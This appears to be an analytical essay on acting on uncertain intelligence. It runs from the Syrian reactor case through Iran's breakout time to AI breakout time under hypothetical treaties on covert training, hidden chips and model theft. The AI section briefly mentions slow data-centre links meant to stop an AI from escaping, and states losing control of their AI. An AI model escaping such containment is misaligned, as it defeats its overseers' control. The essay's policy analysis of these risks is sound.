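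Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the suspected Syrian reactor. Bush told his intelligence chiefs that the matter had "gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how they gave the evidence to two teams that had not worked on the case, and asked one to show that the building was a reactor and the other to show that it was not. The first, a private analyst who was not told where the building stood, recognised a North Korean reactor within days. The second considered chemical weapons, rockets and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad, but the best alternative it could find was that Syria had built a fake reactor.

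Michael Hayden, the CIA director, then told Bush that he had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. His confidence in the second judgement was low because the CIA had found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel and, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, no identifiable means of making the uranium fuel. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies said it had a weapons programme.

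"Low confidence" meant that the physical evidence was thin, not that a weapons programme was unlikely, and several people in the room seem to have thought one was probable. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis complained that everyone apparently agreed the reactor made sense only as part of a weapons programme, yet the failure to find the other plants had reassured people. He could not see why, since the agencies might just not have known where the plants were. Lewis also quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's report that Hayden had deliberately shaped his presentation to discourage an attack, because he thought the intelligence weak. If so, Bush's analysts had partly set the standard he applied.

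Bush had other reasons to refuse. He wrote in his memoir, according to AFP's *Bush says resisted Israeli pressure to bomb Syria site* (2010), that bombing a country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Zenko thinks Bush's main concern was the risk to American interests of attacking another Muslim country. Only Cheney argued for a strike, and two participants told Woodward that Bush rolled his eyes. Cheney had wanted a one percent chance treated as a certainty, but he could not persuade the administration to act on a far more likely threat. By the summer of 2007 the doctrine had little influence on American policy, whatever influence it had in 2001.

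Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, and Assad did not retaliate. Hayden's analysts had expected him to respond to an American strike with all-out war, and Hayden later told Ynet that they had been wrong and the head of Israeli intelligence had been right. Doran suggests in *Red Light, Green Light* that Assad may have held back because Israel kept quiet, which let him pretend that nothing had happened.

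That forecast may have mattered more than the doubts about the programme. In another example with invented numbers, an unanswered threat causes a loss of 1,000 and a strike averts 90% of it. If the strike sets off a war that causes a loss of 400, whether or not the reactor was for weapons, the action threshold is about 44%. If the target does nothing and the strike causes a loss of only 20, the threshold is about 2%. Bush and Olmert could have agreed on the evidence and still made opposite decisions. Olmert also called the reactor an existential threat to Israel, and it posed no such threat to the United States.

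The full answer took nineteen years. Assad's government denied everything, cleared the site and obstructed the IAEA's investigation, and in 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). After Assad fell in late 2024, the new government let inspectors in. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction. It also found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them already in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Syria had made the fuel itself at a plant it never declared.

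So one of the two facilities whose apparent absence had lowered the CIA's confidence existed all along, and Lewis's suspicion was half right. The IAEA did not list a plant for separating plutonium among the undeclared sites. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said that the reactor was almost complete and very efficient at making material for weapons. He added that the intentions of Assad's government "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). A weapons programme is still by far the best explanation for a hidden reactor that could not generate electricity.

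### How the costs compare

The quality of the evidence explains little of the difference in harm between these mistakes. Officials were about as sure of the Yinhe's cargo as they were of Iraq's chemical weapons, and about as wrong. The Yinhe error led to a search, a demand for $13 million and years of Chinese complaints. The Iraq error led to a war in which hundreds of thousands of people died. The two searches also answered the questions they were meant to answer. The strike on al-Shifa left the question about that site permanently unresolved. The strike on al-Kibar hit a real reactor, but for almost two decades afterward inspectors could not do their job, and the uranium remained outside their control through a civil war. Assad might have kept them out anyway, but after Israel bombed the site he had something to hide and little to gain by letting them see it.

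But a government that does not act on a true suspicion leaves the danger in place. Bush's alternative to a strike in 2007 was to expose the reactor and press Syria through the UN and the IAEA to dismantle it. This might have worked, but the reactor was weeks or months from starting up, and once it held fuel an attack could have spread radioactive material down the Euphrates. Hayden worried that if Assad were warned, he would put a day-care centre in the building. Bruce Riedel, in Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013), noted that because of the strike nobody had to fear that Islamic radicals would capture a Syrian reactor in the civil war. In 2014, Islamic State took most of the province where the reactor had stood.

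A false accusation can add to this danger. When the Yinhe turned out to be carrying toys, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, told the Los Angeles Times he worried that the episode would make everyone "super-cautious". Fourteen years later, after the far worse mistake in Iraq, Gates was Bush's defence secretary and opposed a strike on al-Kibar, partly because he doubted the wisdom of entering another conflict based on intelligence, this time from Israel. His caution was reasonable given the evidence he had. But if Israel had been equally cautious, or had lacked the aircraft, the false accusation against Iraq might have helped Syria get a working plutonium reactor.

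## How a short breakout time leaves leaders with less evidence

In 2007 the American agencies had several months to test their evidence on al-Kibar, and they used some of that time to have two fresh teams argue over it. A government that thinks its rival is weeks from a bomb can't do this. How much time it has depends largely on the rival's breakout time, which is how long a state needs to reach the prohibited capability once it decides to cheat.

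### What nuclear breakout time measures

Nuclear specialists use "breakout time" more narrowly. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* defines it as the time a country needs to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Weapon-grade uranium is more than 90% U-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, while natural uranium is less than 1% U-235. The institute puts the amount needed for one weapon at about 27 kg, though many analysts use 25 kg.

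A country usually enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, so its breakout time depends on how many centrifuges it has and how good they are. It depends even more on how enriched the country's stock already is. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90%. Analysts also have to guess how quickly the country could reconfigure its machines and how many would break, and they often assume the worst case.

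Breakout time does not include building the bomb, though Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, lists the belief that it does as a common misperception. After enrichment, engineers must turn the gas into powder and then metal, shape the core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile or other delivery system. Former American officials have said this could take Iran about a year, according to the Arms Control Association. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put Iran six months from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb and about two years from having the bomb itself.

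Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb after deciding to build one. Every country has a breakout time, and even a short one is almost no evidence of how likely that decision is. A country can stay a few weeks from having the material for years without deciding to build a bomb, because its leaders want the option or want something to bargain with.

### Warning that arrives in time

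For a threat of punishment to stop a state from breaking out, someone has to detect the cheating, the rival government has to confirm it, and the response has to take effect, all before the state finishes. Suppose each step takes a month. With a breakout time of a year, there are nine months to spare. With three months, there are none, and any delay means failure. With one month, the state finishes at about the time its rival first notices. The response window is the breakout time left after detection for a rival to act effectively.

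This idea is much older than the argument over Iran. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, American officials deciding whether to let a country extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel had to consider, above all, whether the United States would get "timely warning" of any diversion, well before the country could turn the material into an explosive device. That standard is based on the time needed to make a device, while breakout time includes only the time needed to get the material. Much of the later dispute about Iran was about which of the two matters.

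### One report or five

Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival is cheating. Every month it receives an alarming intelligence report that is three times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is innocent. Each report triples the odds of cheating, from 1:99 to 3:99, then to 9:99.

| Alarming reports received | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | about 3% |
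| Two | about 8% |
| Three | about 21% |
| Four | 45% |
| Five | about 71% |

If the breakout time is five months, the government could see all five reports and have reason to think that its rival is probably cheating. If it is one month, the government sees only the first report and must decide when the probability of cheating is 3%, even though the intelligence is just as good. The government also has to allow time for its response to work. If that takes two months, a government facing a five-month breakout time can wait for only three reports, and must decide when the probability is 21%.

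The table assumes that every report is alarming, which is the best case for waiting, and that the reports are independent. If a cheating state produces an alarming report in 60% of months and an innocent one does so in 20%, a quiet month halves the odds that the state is cheating. Over five months, a cheating state would produce an average of three alarming reports and two quiet ones, which would leave the estimated probability of cheating at only about 6%. It would produce five alarming reports in a row only about 8% of the time.

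### What waiting is worth

A government that can wait should sometimes do so even when the probability is above the action threshold, p*. In the earlier starting case, a correct response brings a net benefit of 480, a mistaken one causes a harm of 20, and p* is 4%. Suppose suspicion stands at 6% and the next report will arrive before it is too late to respond. Responding now has an expected net benefit of 10. Waiting a month and responding only if the report is alarming raises that to about 13.5. The government gives up some chance of stopping a real violator, but it avoids four-fifths of its mistaken responses.

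With one more report to come, waiting is the better choice up to a probability of about 7.7%. With four more to come and no penalty for delay, it is better up to 40%, because four quiet months could still bring the probability below 4%. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value, and it is a good reason to require a probability far above p* before acting.

Delay usually carries a risk. If there is a 10% chance that a cheating state will finish before the next report, the threshold for acting in the one-report case falls from 7.7% to about 6.8%. If the chance is 50%, it falls to about 4.5%. If the state is certain to finish first, waiting has no value and the threshold is p*, or 4%.

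A short breakout time removes the reason to demand a probability above p* before responding, but it gives no reason to accept a lower one. The threshold falls to 1% only if the stakes put p* at 1%. In the starting case, a government with time for only one report has evidence for only a 3% probability, which is still below its threshold, so the right decision is not to respond. This is uncomfortable for the leader, who has to accept a 3% chance of a disaster that nobody will have another opportunity to prevent.

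A short breakout time can even raise the threshold for acting, because fewer responses are quick enough to work. Sanctions seldom change a government's mind within a month, and negotiating an inspection at Kumchang-ri took much longer than that. If force is the only response left, the relevant threshold is the one for war, about 27% in the earlier example. Four reports would have raised the probability above that threshold, but one report leaves it far below.

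If evidence of a rival's decision to build a bomb could not arrive in time, a government may also conclude that it has to attack and destroy the capability before the rival decides. The probability in the formula then becomes the chance that the rival will choose to build a bomb at some point, rather than the chance that it is cheating now. Leaders made roughly this argument about Iran.

### From a year to less than a week

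In the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, breakout time was the main argument for an agreement. FPRI (2015), an American foreign policy institute, reported that Secretary of State John Kerry promised to extend it from "about two months" to at least a year. The deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, with a stock of about 300 kg and just over 5,000 old centrifuges. The Obama administration said these limits achieved the promised year. The deal also gave inspectors better access, so leaders gained inspection reports as well as time.

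After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began openly exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, notifying the IAEA in advance. Estimates of Iran's breakout time then fell steadily.

| Date | Estimate | What Iran would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | 2–3 months | Uranium for one bomb |
| Under the 2015 deal | about 12 months | Uranium for one bomb |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Uranium for one bomb |
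| May 2025 | probably less than a week | Uranium for one bomb |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | 3–6 months | A weapon |
| After the June 2025 strikes | 9–12 months | A weapon |

The breakout estimate of less than a week came from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security's *Why War?*, and hardly anyone disputed it. By late May 2025 Iran had about 409 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, nearly 50% more than in February and enough for nine weapons if enriched further. The estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon come from American intelligence, as reported by JNS (2026).

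There was agreement about Iran's uranium, but not about whether Iran was building a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which estimated that Iran could produce the material for a bomb in less than a week, also judged that Iran was "almost certainly" not producing weapons. The IAEA reported in May that it had no credible indications of an ongoing weapons programme.

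According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), American and Israeli intelligence did detect worrying signs around March 2024 that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgy that could help them build a weapon. By July, the American agencies had stopped stating that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring a quicker route to a crude bomb. American officials maintained that none of this amounted to a decision to build one. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American forces struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the tunnels at Isfahan.

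### Acting before a decision

At a closed Senate hearing on 17 June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe defended acting without proof that Iran had decided to build a weapon. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field, and he mocked the idea that it did not intend to score. A week earlier, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, had accepted that Khamenei had not made the final decision, but warned that if he did, Iran could produce the uranium for up to ten weapons in three weeks.

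A leader can order a bomb in secret, and foreign intelligence might not learn of the order for weeks. If the country can produce the material for a bomb in a week, an assessment that the leader has not given the order is reassuring for only a week. Uranium enriched to 60% also has little civilian use, so producing it is some evidence that a state wants a bomb, although it is almost as consistent with wanting leverage. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that American analysts, faced with such evidence, held out for conclusive signs of weapons work, while Israeli intelligence, which had missed the Hamas attack of October 2023, favoured early warning and preemptive action.

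However, after a week Iran would have had only the uranium, and by the American estimate it would still have been three to six months from a weapon, long enough for several more reports. The first of these could have been a confirmed diversion of Iran's declared uranium, which would be close to proof and far stronger than the reports in the example above. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article* argued that inspectors would detect such a diversion within a few weeks at worst, and perhaps on the day it happened. In the institute's worst case, though, Iran might spend four months secretly preparing the other parts of a weapon before touching the uranium, so much of the total time could pass before inspectors had a diversion to detect.

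Supporters of the strikes could answer that by then it would be too late to do much. Iran kept its 60% uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Good Authority's *U.S. bombs Iran over nuclear fears* (2025). Once it had enriched that material further, it could have finished the bomb in a workshop that nobody had found. In the formula, the effectiveness of a strike, e, falls sharply when the uranium leaves the known sites. I think this is the best argument for counting the time needed to produce the material rather than a weapon. But an earlier attack isn't certain to destroy the material either. The June strikes left the 60% stock in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

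Several officials did not distinguish between producing enough uranium for a bomb and building the bomb. The White House press secretary said on 19 June that Iran needed "a couple of weeks" to finish producing a weapon, and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reportedly estimated 15 days. These figures are plausible for the uranium but not for a bomb. Senator Chris Murphy, who had received an intelligence briefing, said that Iran was not close to a deliverable weapon.

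The competing reading is that the president overrode sound analysis. Asked about Gabbard's testimony, Trump said, "I don't care what she said," and added that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. Hours before the American strikes, Gabbard said that Iran could produce one "within weeks". O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, argues that the failure at each stage lay in the president's decisions, not in the analysis.

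This seems only partly fair for June 2025. A president could believe everything Gabbard said in March and still decide that he couldn't risk waiting for an order he might never hear about. That judgement about stakes and timing would be his to make, not the analysts'. But in public Trump instead disputed the finding itself, and nobody has shown that he had better evidence than his agencies.

### Why Israel and the United States attacked when they did

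A short breakout time alone can't explain the date of the attack. In October 2023, Iran could already produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, but neither Israel nor the United States bombed its enrichment plants for another twenty months. The drop in breakout time from weeks to less than a week made waiting somewhat riskier, but several other things changed much more.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* calls Iran's weapons research a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. An attack had also become much safer, because Israel had destroyed Iran's best air defences in October 2024 and the war in Lebanon had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally on Israel's border. Israeli intelligence expected that advantage to shrink, because it believed Iran would expand its arsenal from about 2,500 ballistic missiles to 8,000 within two years. General Eyal Zamir,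 Israel's military chief, cited the missiles, the weakened allies and the nuclear advances together. Blair reportedly answered "why Saddam?" by saying that it was possible, and the same answer would explain a good part of Israel's decision.

The Council on Foreign Relations writes that the growth in Iran's uranium stock, which the IAEA reported in May, prompted the American strikes in June. The growth probably contributed, but according to Just Security, the American military had drafted its main options for attacking Iran by mid-February, after Netanyahu briefed Trump on Israel's intelligence. In April Trump still refused to give Israel the bombs it wanted for Fordow, and his officials pressed Israel to wait for diplomacy. Trump seems to have changed his mind for several reasons after Israel forced him to decide, although only the internal records could show how much the estimates influenced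 him.

### The war of 2026

The second case is harder to defend as a response to a short breakout time, because the breakout time had lengthened. After the June strikes, American intelligence thought Iran needed nine to twelve months for a weapon, up from three to six. Shortly before the new war, the Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* estimated that Iran would need years to rebuild its enrichment plants and months to make even small amounts of bomb-grade uranium.

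Yet officials making the public case for the attack cited very short timelines. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 22 February that Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, had said Iran was about a week from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, according to Time (2026). Witkoff's figure would have made sense in May 2025, when Iran had two working enrichment plants. By 2026 both were probably unusable, as the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) points out, and there was no sign that Iran was digging up its 60% uranium. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, answered "no" when CNN asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb.

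American intelligence chiefs gave a more confusing account, and none of it supports a figure of two weeks. Gabbard's written testimony of March 2026 stated that the earlier strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. At the hearing, she said instead that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026). She declined to say whether Iran was an imminent nuclear threat (Roll Call, 2026). Ratcliffe took a harder line and said that Iran had been continuing its nuclear and missile development (Jewish Insider, 2026).

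Trump may have believed the short breakout estimates. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* draws on recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's briefings to reporters, and concludes that his technical mistakes probably helped persuade Trump that the talks were failing. The association opposed the war, and its conclusion is an inference. If it is right, a breakout estimate did influence the decision, but the estimate was wrong and the government's own analysts could have corrected it.

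The administration also gave reasons that had little to do with breakout. Fortune (2026) reported that officials variously described the strikes as a blow to the nuclear programme and as a way to preempt an Iranian missile attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Washington knew that Israel was about to attack and expected Iran to retaliate against American forces. On the first day, an unnamed official told reporters that the ultimate danger was nuclear but that the short-term threat was Iran's conventional missiles. Grossi said on 2 March that the attackers had not yet hit any nuclear facilities. On this evidence, short breakout estimates were more a justification for the 2026 war than a cause of it.

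Defenders of the war have a better argument than the two-week claim. Inspectors had not seen Iran's 60% uranium since June 2025, and nobody outside Iran knew the condition of a third enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan the day before Israel's first attack. If that plant had survived and Iran could reach the uranium, the true breakout time might have been much shorter than the official estimates. This uncertainty justifies widening the range of the estimate, but it does not justify stating the lowest value as fact.

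Five days before the war, ABC News (2026) reported that the Institute for Science and International Security put the chance of an Iranian decision to build a weapon at 40 to 50%. If Iran tried, the institute gave it less than a 15% chance of succeeding quickly and a 42% chance over a longer period. Multiplying these gives less than 8% for a quick bomb and about 17 to 21% for a later one. These risks are well above Cheney's 1%, and they are serious even if nobody treats them as certainties. They also suggest that most of the danger lay further off, when there was still time to learn more.

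American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February and planned technical talks for the following week. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was within reach and Iran would accept broad verification. He may have been too hopeful, and Trump said he was unhappy with how Iran was negotiating. Still, a few more weeks of talks would have tested Iran's offer, at little risk if the American estimate of nine to twelve months was about right. James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?* that the administration never fully vetted the war or decided what it was trying to accomplish. The charge that leaders overrode sound analysis is much stronger here than for June 2025.

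### Where matters stood in late 2026

A fragile ceasefire began on 7 April, but the two sides exchanged fire again in June. That month they also agreed on an interim deal that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear questions, according to Fortune (2026). More fighting followed. On 2 November, Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reported that the latest round of mediation had ended without a breakthrough. A week later, Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that Trump considered new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks.

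The war seems to have done little to delay an Iranian weapon. In May, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran needed up to a year to build one, the same as before the war, according to Aaj News' *US intelligence* (2026). In *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), the physicist James Acton put the odds of an Iranian weapon within three years at 50%. The war's opening attacks also killed Khamenei, whose refusal to order a bomb had been central to the American judgement that Iran was not building one. His son and successor, Mojtaba, is reportedly more hardline.

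Outsiders now know much less than they did before the first strikes. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency's estimate of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% dates from 13 June 2025, and it cannot establish how much there is now or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

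This weakens the case for waiting, and breakout estimates do not capture the effect. Extra months are useful only if they bring evidence. Suppose that, without inspectors, an alarming monthly report is only 1.2 times as likely if a state is cheating as if it is innocent. Twelve such reports in a row would raise the estimated probability of cheating from 1% to about 8%, roughly as much as two of the stronger reports would. The strikes of June 2025 added perhaps six months to the time Iran needed for a weapon, but they also ended the inspections that would have provided useful evidence during those months.

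## How short AI breakout estimates could lower the bar

Analysts could estimate Iran's breakout time because inspectors had weighed its uranium and counted its centrifuges. Some researchers now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. If rival powers agreed to limit the training of advanced AI, or the computing power available for it, one of them might secretly break the agreement. AI breakout time is how long that state would need to reach the prohibited capability. No such agreement exists, so the estimates concern hypothetical treaties and a future AI industry. They range from a few months to more than a decade.

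### What a secret AI project would need

A state could cheat by disguising a forbidden training run as permitted work in a data centre that inspectors know about, or by using undeclared chips. The known data centre would give it far more computing power, but inspectors would know where to look. Undeclared chips are harder to find, but a state can hide only a limited number because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces.

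It is also unclear when an AI breakout is complete. A nuclear weapon takes roughly 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, but nobody knows how much training would produce an AI system that could overturn the balance of power. Some researchers estimate how long a cheating state would need to overtake its rival's best permitted model. Others estimate the time to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that could take many years longer.

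Both kinds of estimate depend heavily on the AI model the project starts with. A state that already has AI close to the treaty's limit, or steals it, has less work left. It also needs chips, and good algorithms to get more capability out of them. AI systems can do part of the research, and the work speeds up as they improve, so the last part of a breakout may be much quicker than the first.

Some evidence suggests that chips and know-how leak. The US Justice Department has charged three people with conspiring to divert American AI technology to China, and the prosecutor said such schemes earn billions of dollars. The AI company Anthropic says China is only slightly behind the American frontier because of export control evasion and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic made this claim while arguing for tighter controls, which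 would also hold back its competitors. Smuggling would also be harder under a treaty that had both governments count the chips. Still, the treaty's designers could hardly assume that nothing would leak.

### Gan's estimate for a rival with its own AI industry

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause in AI development by a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI when the leader has a system that can automate machine learning engineering, but their computing power keeps growing. At some point the follower secretly restarts its whole research programme.

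The follower then advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes. For the last stretch the follower has to rely mostly on its own slower research, so it needs twelve months to make up a six-month lead. If its own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time T is:

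T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace before the pause, T is about twice the original lead when diffusion supplied 80% of its progress, and about equal to the lead when diffusion supplied almost none.

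In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. So the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it takes to catch up.

| When the follower restarts | Catch-up time in the main case | Catch-up time with the leader's computing power |
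|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Month 24 | 5.74 months | 1.2 months |

In the right-hand column, the follower is still six months behind but gets no help from diffusion. The leader's visible lead is the same in every row. In the main case, inspectors who needed ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would catch up before they noticed.

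The twelve-month figure is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted his model to. He does derive the window's shrinkage, which follows fairly directly from letting computing power grow while permitted AI does not advance. In his model, a treaty that also stopped the follower's computing power from growing would stop the window from shrinking.

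A follower that overtakes a paused leader also doesn't necessarily win. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader after a year. But the leader is still first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at about month 40, even if it waits out a 36-month pause before restarting. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Gan therefore has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it before either side advanced further.

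### Plan A's estimate for a hidden stock of chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Because each government watches nearly all of the other's computers, one that cheats can't secretly restart its whole programme and has to rely on the chips it managed to hide.

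The scenario's supplement on covert projects gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments were competent. In the branch of the story where China tries this, its covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in 2029, and roughly half of that computing power is used for AI research.

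Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the hidden share at 1.5%, slightly above the top of the supplement's interval. Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, reports that a project of that size would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The deal is supposed to have achieved its purpose by then.

The supplement's interval describes what China could hide without the United States getting *unambiguous* evidence of a violation. American intelligence might well have ambiguous evidence, such as missing shipments or a defector's story, and U.S. leaders would have to decide what to do about it. So even a treaty that worked as its designers hoped could regularly produce the kind of suspicion Cheney was talking about.

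Plan A estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that a government would not find it worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down even if the secret project failed. This objection is a fair reason to expect more cheating than the 10% figure alone suggests, but it doesn't make the cheating more likely to succeed.

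A leader who followed the one percent doctrine literally would not find "less than 10%" reassuring. But that figure is the chance that a project would succeed if it already existed. If there were only a one in ten chance that China had started one, the chance of a successful breakout would be below 1%.

### Why one estimate is months and the other is years

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their figures suggest, since Gan borrowed several of his inputs from the group. The main difference is how much computing power they assume the cheating state can use. To show how much this matters, the table gives rough estimates, calculated with Gan's equations, of how long a hidden project would need to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The project has a fixed stock of chips, learns nothing from anybody else and escapes detection. In the middle column, it starts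 from the model at which Gan's pause begins, and in the right-hand column, from a model halfway along his capability scale.

| Hidden research computing, as a share of the leader's at the start of the pause | From the model at the start of the pause | From a model halfway along |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 years | 11 months |
| 5% | 12 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.5% | 37 years | 9 years |

The hidden chips in Plan A make up about 0.5% of the world's computing power for AI research. If the leading project had a tenth of that power, the hidden chips would equal 5% of the project's computing power. This gives a breakout estimate of twelve years, which fits Alexander's "north of a decade". But these figures depend on Gan's assumption that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power. If it sped up in proportion to computing power, the estimate would be more than fifty years.

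Starting from the halfway model cuts the time by about three-quarters, because that model already makes research about three times as fast and there is less left to do. Plan A's writers accept that covert projects would be much more worrying if a deal began after AI had automated AI research. The permitted AI in their scenario also improves through the early 2030s, so a copy would be more useful the later it was stolen. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The slow connections are meant to stop the AI from escaping, but they would also hinder thieves.

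Leaked algorithms would also help a hidden project. If a better method let it do the same research with a quarter of the computing power, every time in the table would halve. A more radical discovery could make chip counts almost useless. In a discussion of the scenario, reposted with the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant pointed out that if both governments knew of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each could secretly run many such systems. Another thought this unlikely, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Nobody has settled that question, and it affects the estimate more than the exact number of hidden chips does.

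The same policy can lengthen or shorten the breakout time. In Gan's model, letting computing power grow during a pause is dangerous because the cheating state can use the new chips. Plan A recommends letting it grow, partly because new chips would go to audited data centres and make the hidden stock relatively less important, whereas new ideas would leak to the hidden project. Each position is right under its own assumptions, and the choice between them depends on whether inspectors can tell what a known data centre is doing.

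### The argument for a lower bar

The argument that short AI breakout estimates could push leaders towards something like Cheney's rule has four premises:

1. A covert AI breakout could be decisive, because it would give one state lasting dominance, or catastrophic, because that state would lose control of its AI.
2. The breakout could be complete before other governments had confirmed their suspicions.
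3. Leaders will believe that a breakout could be this dangerous and this fast.
4. An early response would stop it.

Leaders may therefore act on weak evidence. This forecast depends more on what they believe than on what is true. If they think that a breakout would be fast and decisive and that they could stop it, they may act early even if they are wrong on every point. The accuracy of those beliefs does matter to whether acting early would be justified.

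Leaders could also accept all four premises and still refuse to act, because the argument leaves out the harm from acting mistakenly, which is F in the formula for the action threshold. Cheney's rule leaves out F by treating the threat as certain, but a leader who reasons only from these four premises leaves it out without claiming certainty.

### Would a breakout be decisive or catastrophic?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, makes the best-known case that an AI breakout would threaten other states. It says that a country with sole possession of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". It also warns that a state that lost control of its AI in a hurried race would endanger every other state. Many objections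 to claims about dominance do not apply to this second danger, because it does not depend on the cheating state gaining an advantage.

No one has measured either danger. Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe for full-speed development, and 25% in a lower case, but both figures are inputs to an illustrative scenario. This premise is a forecast about technology.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, rather than in a sudden leap. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportional gains, and even brilliant designs still have to be manufactured. On this view, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

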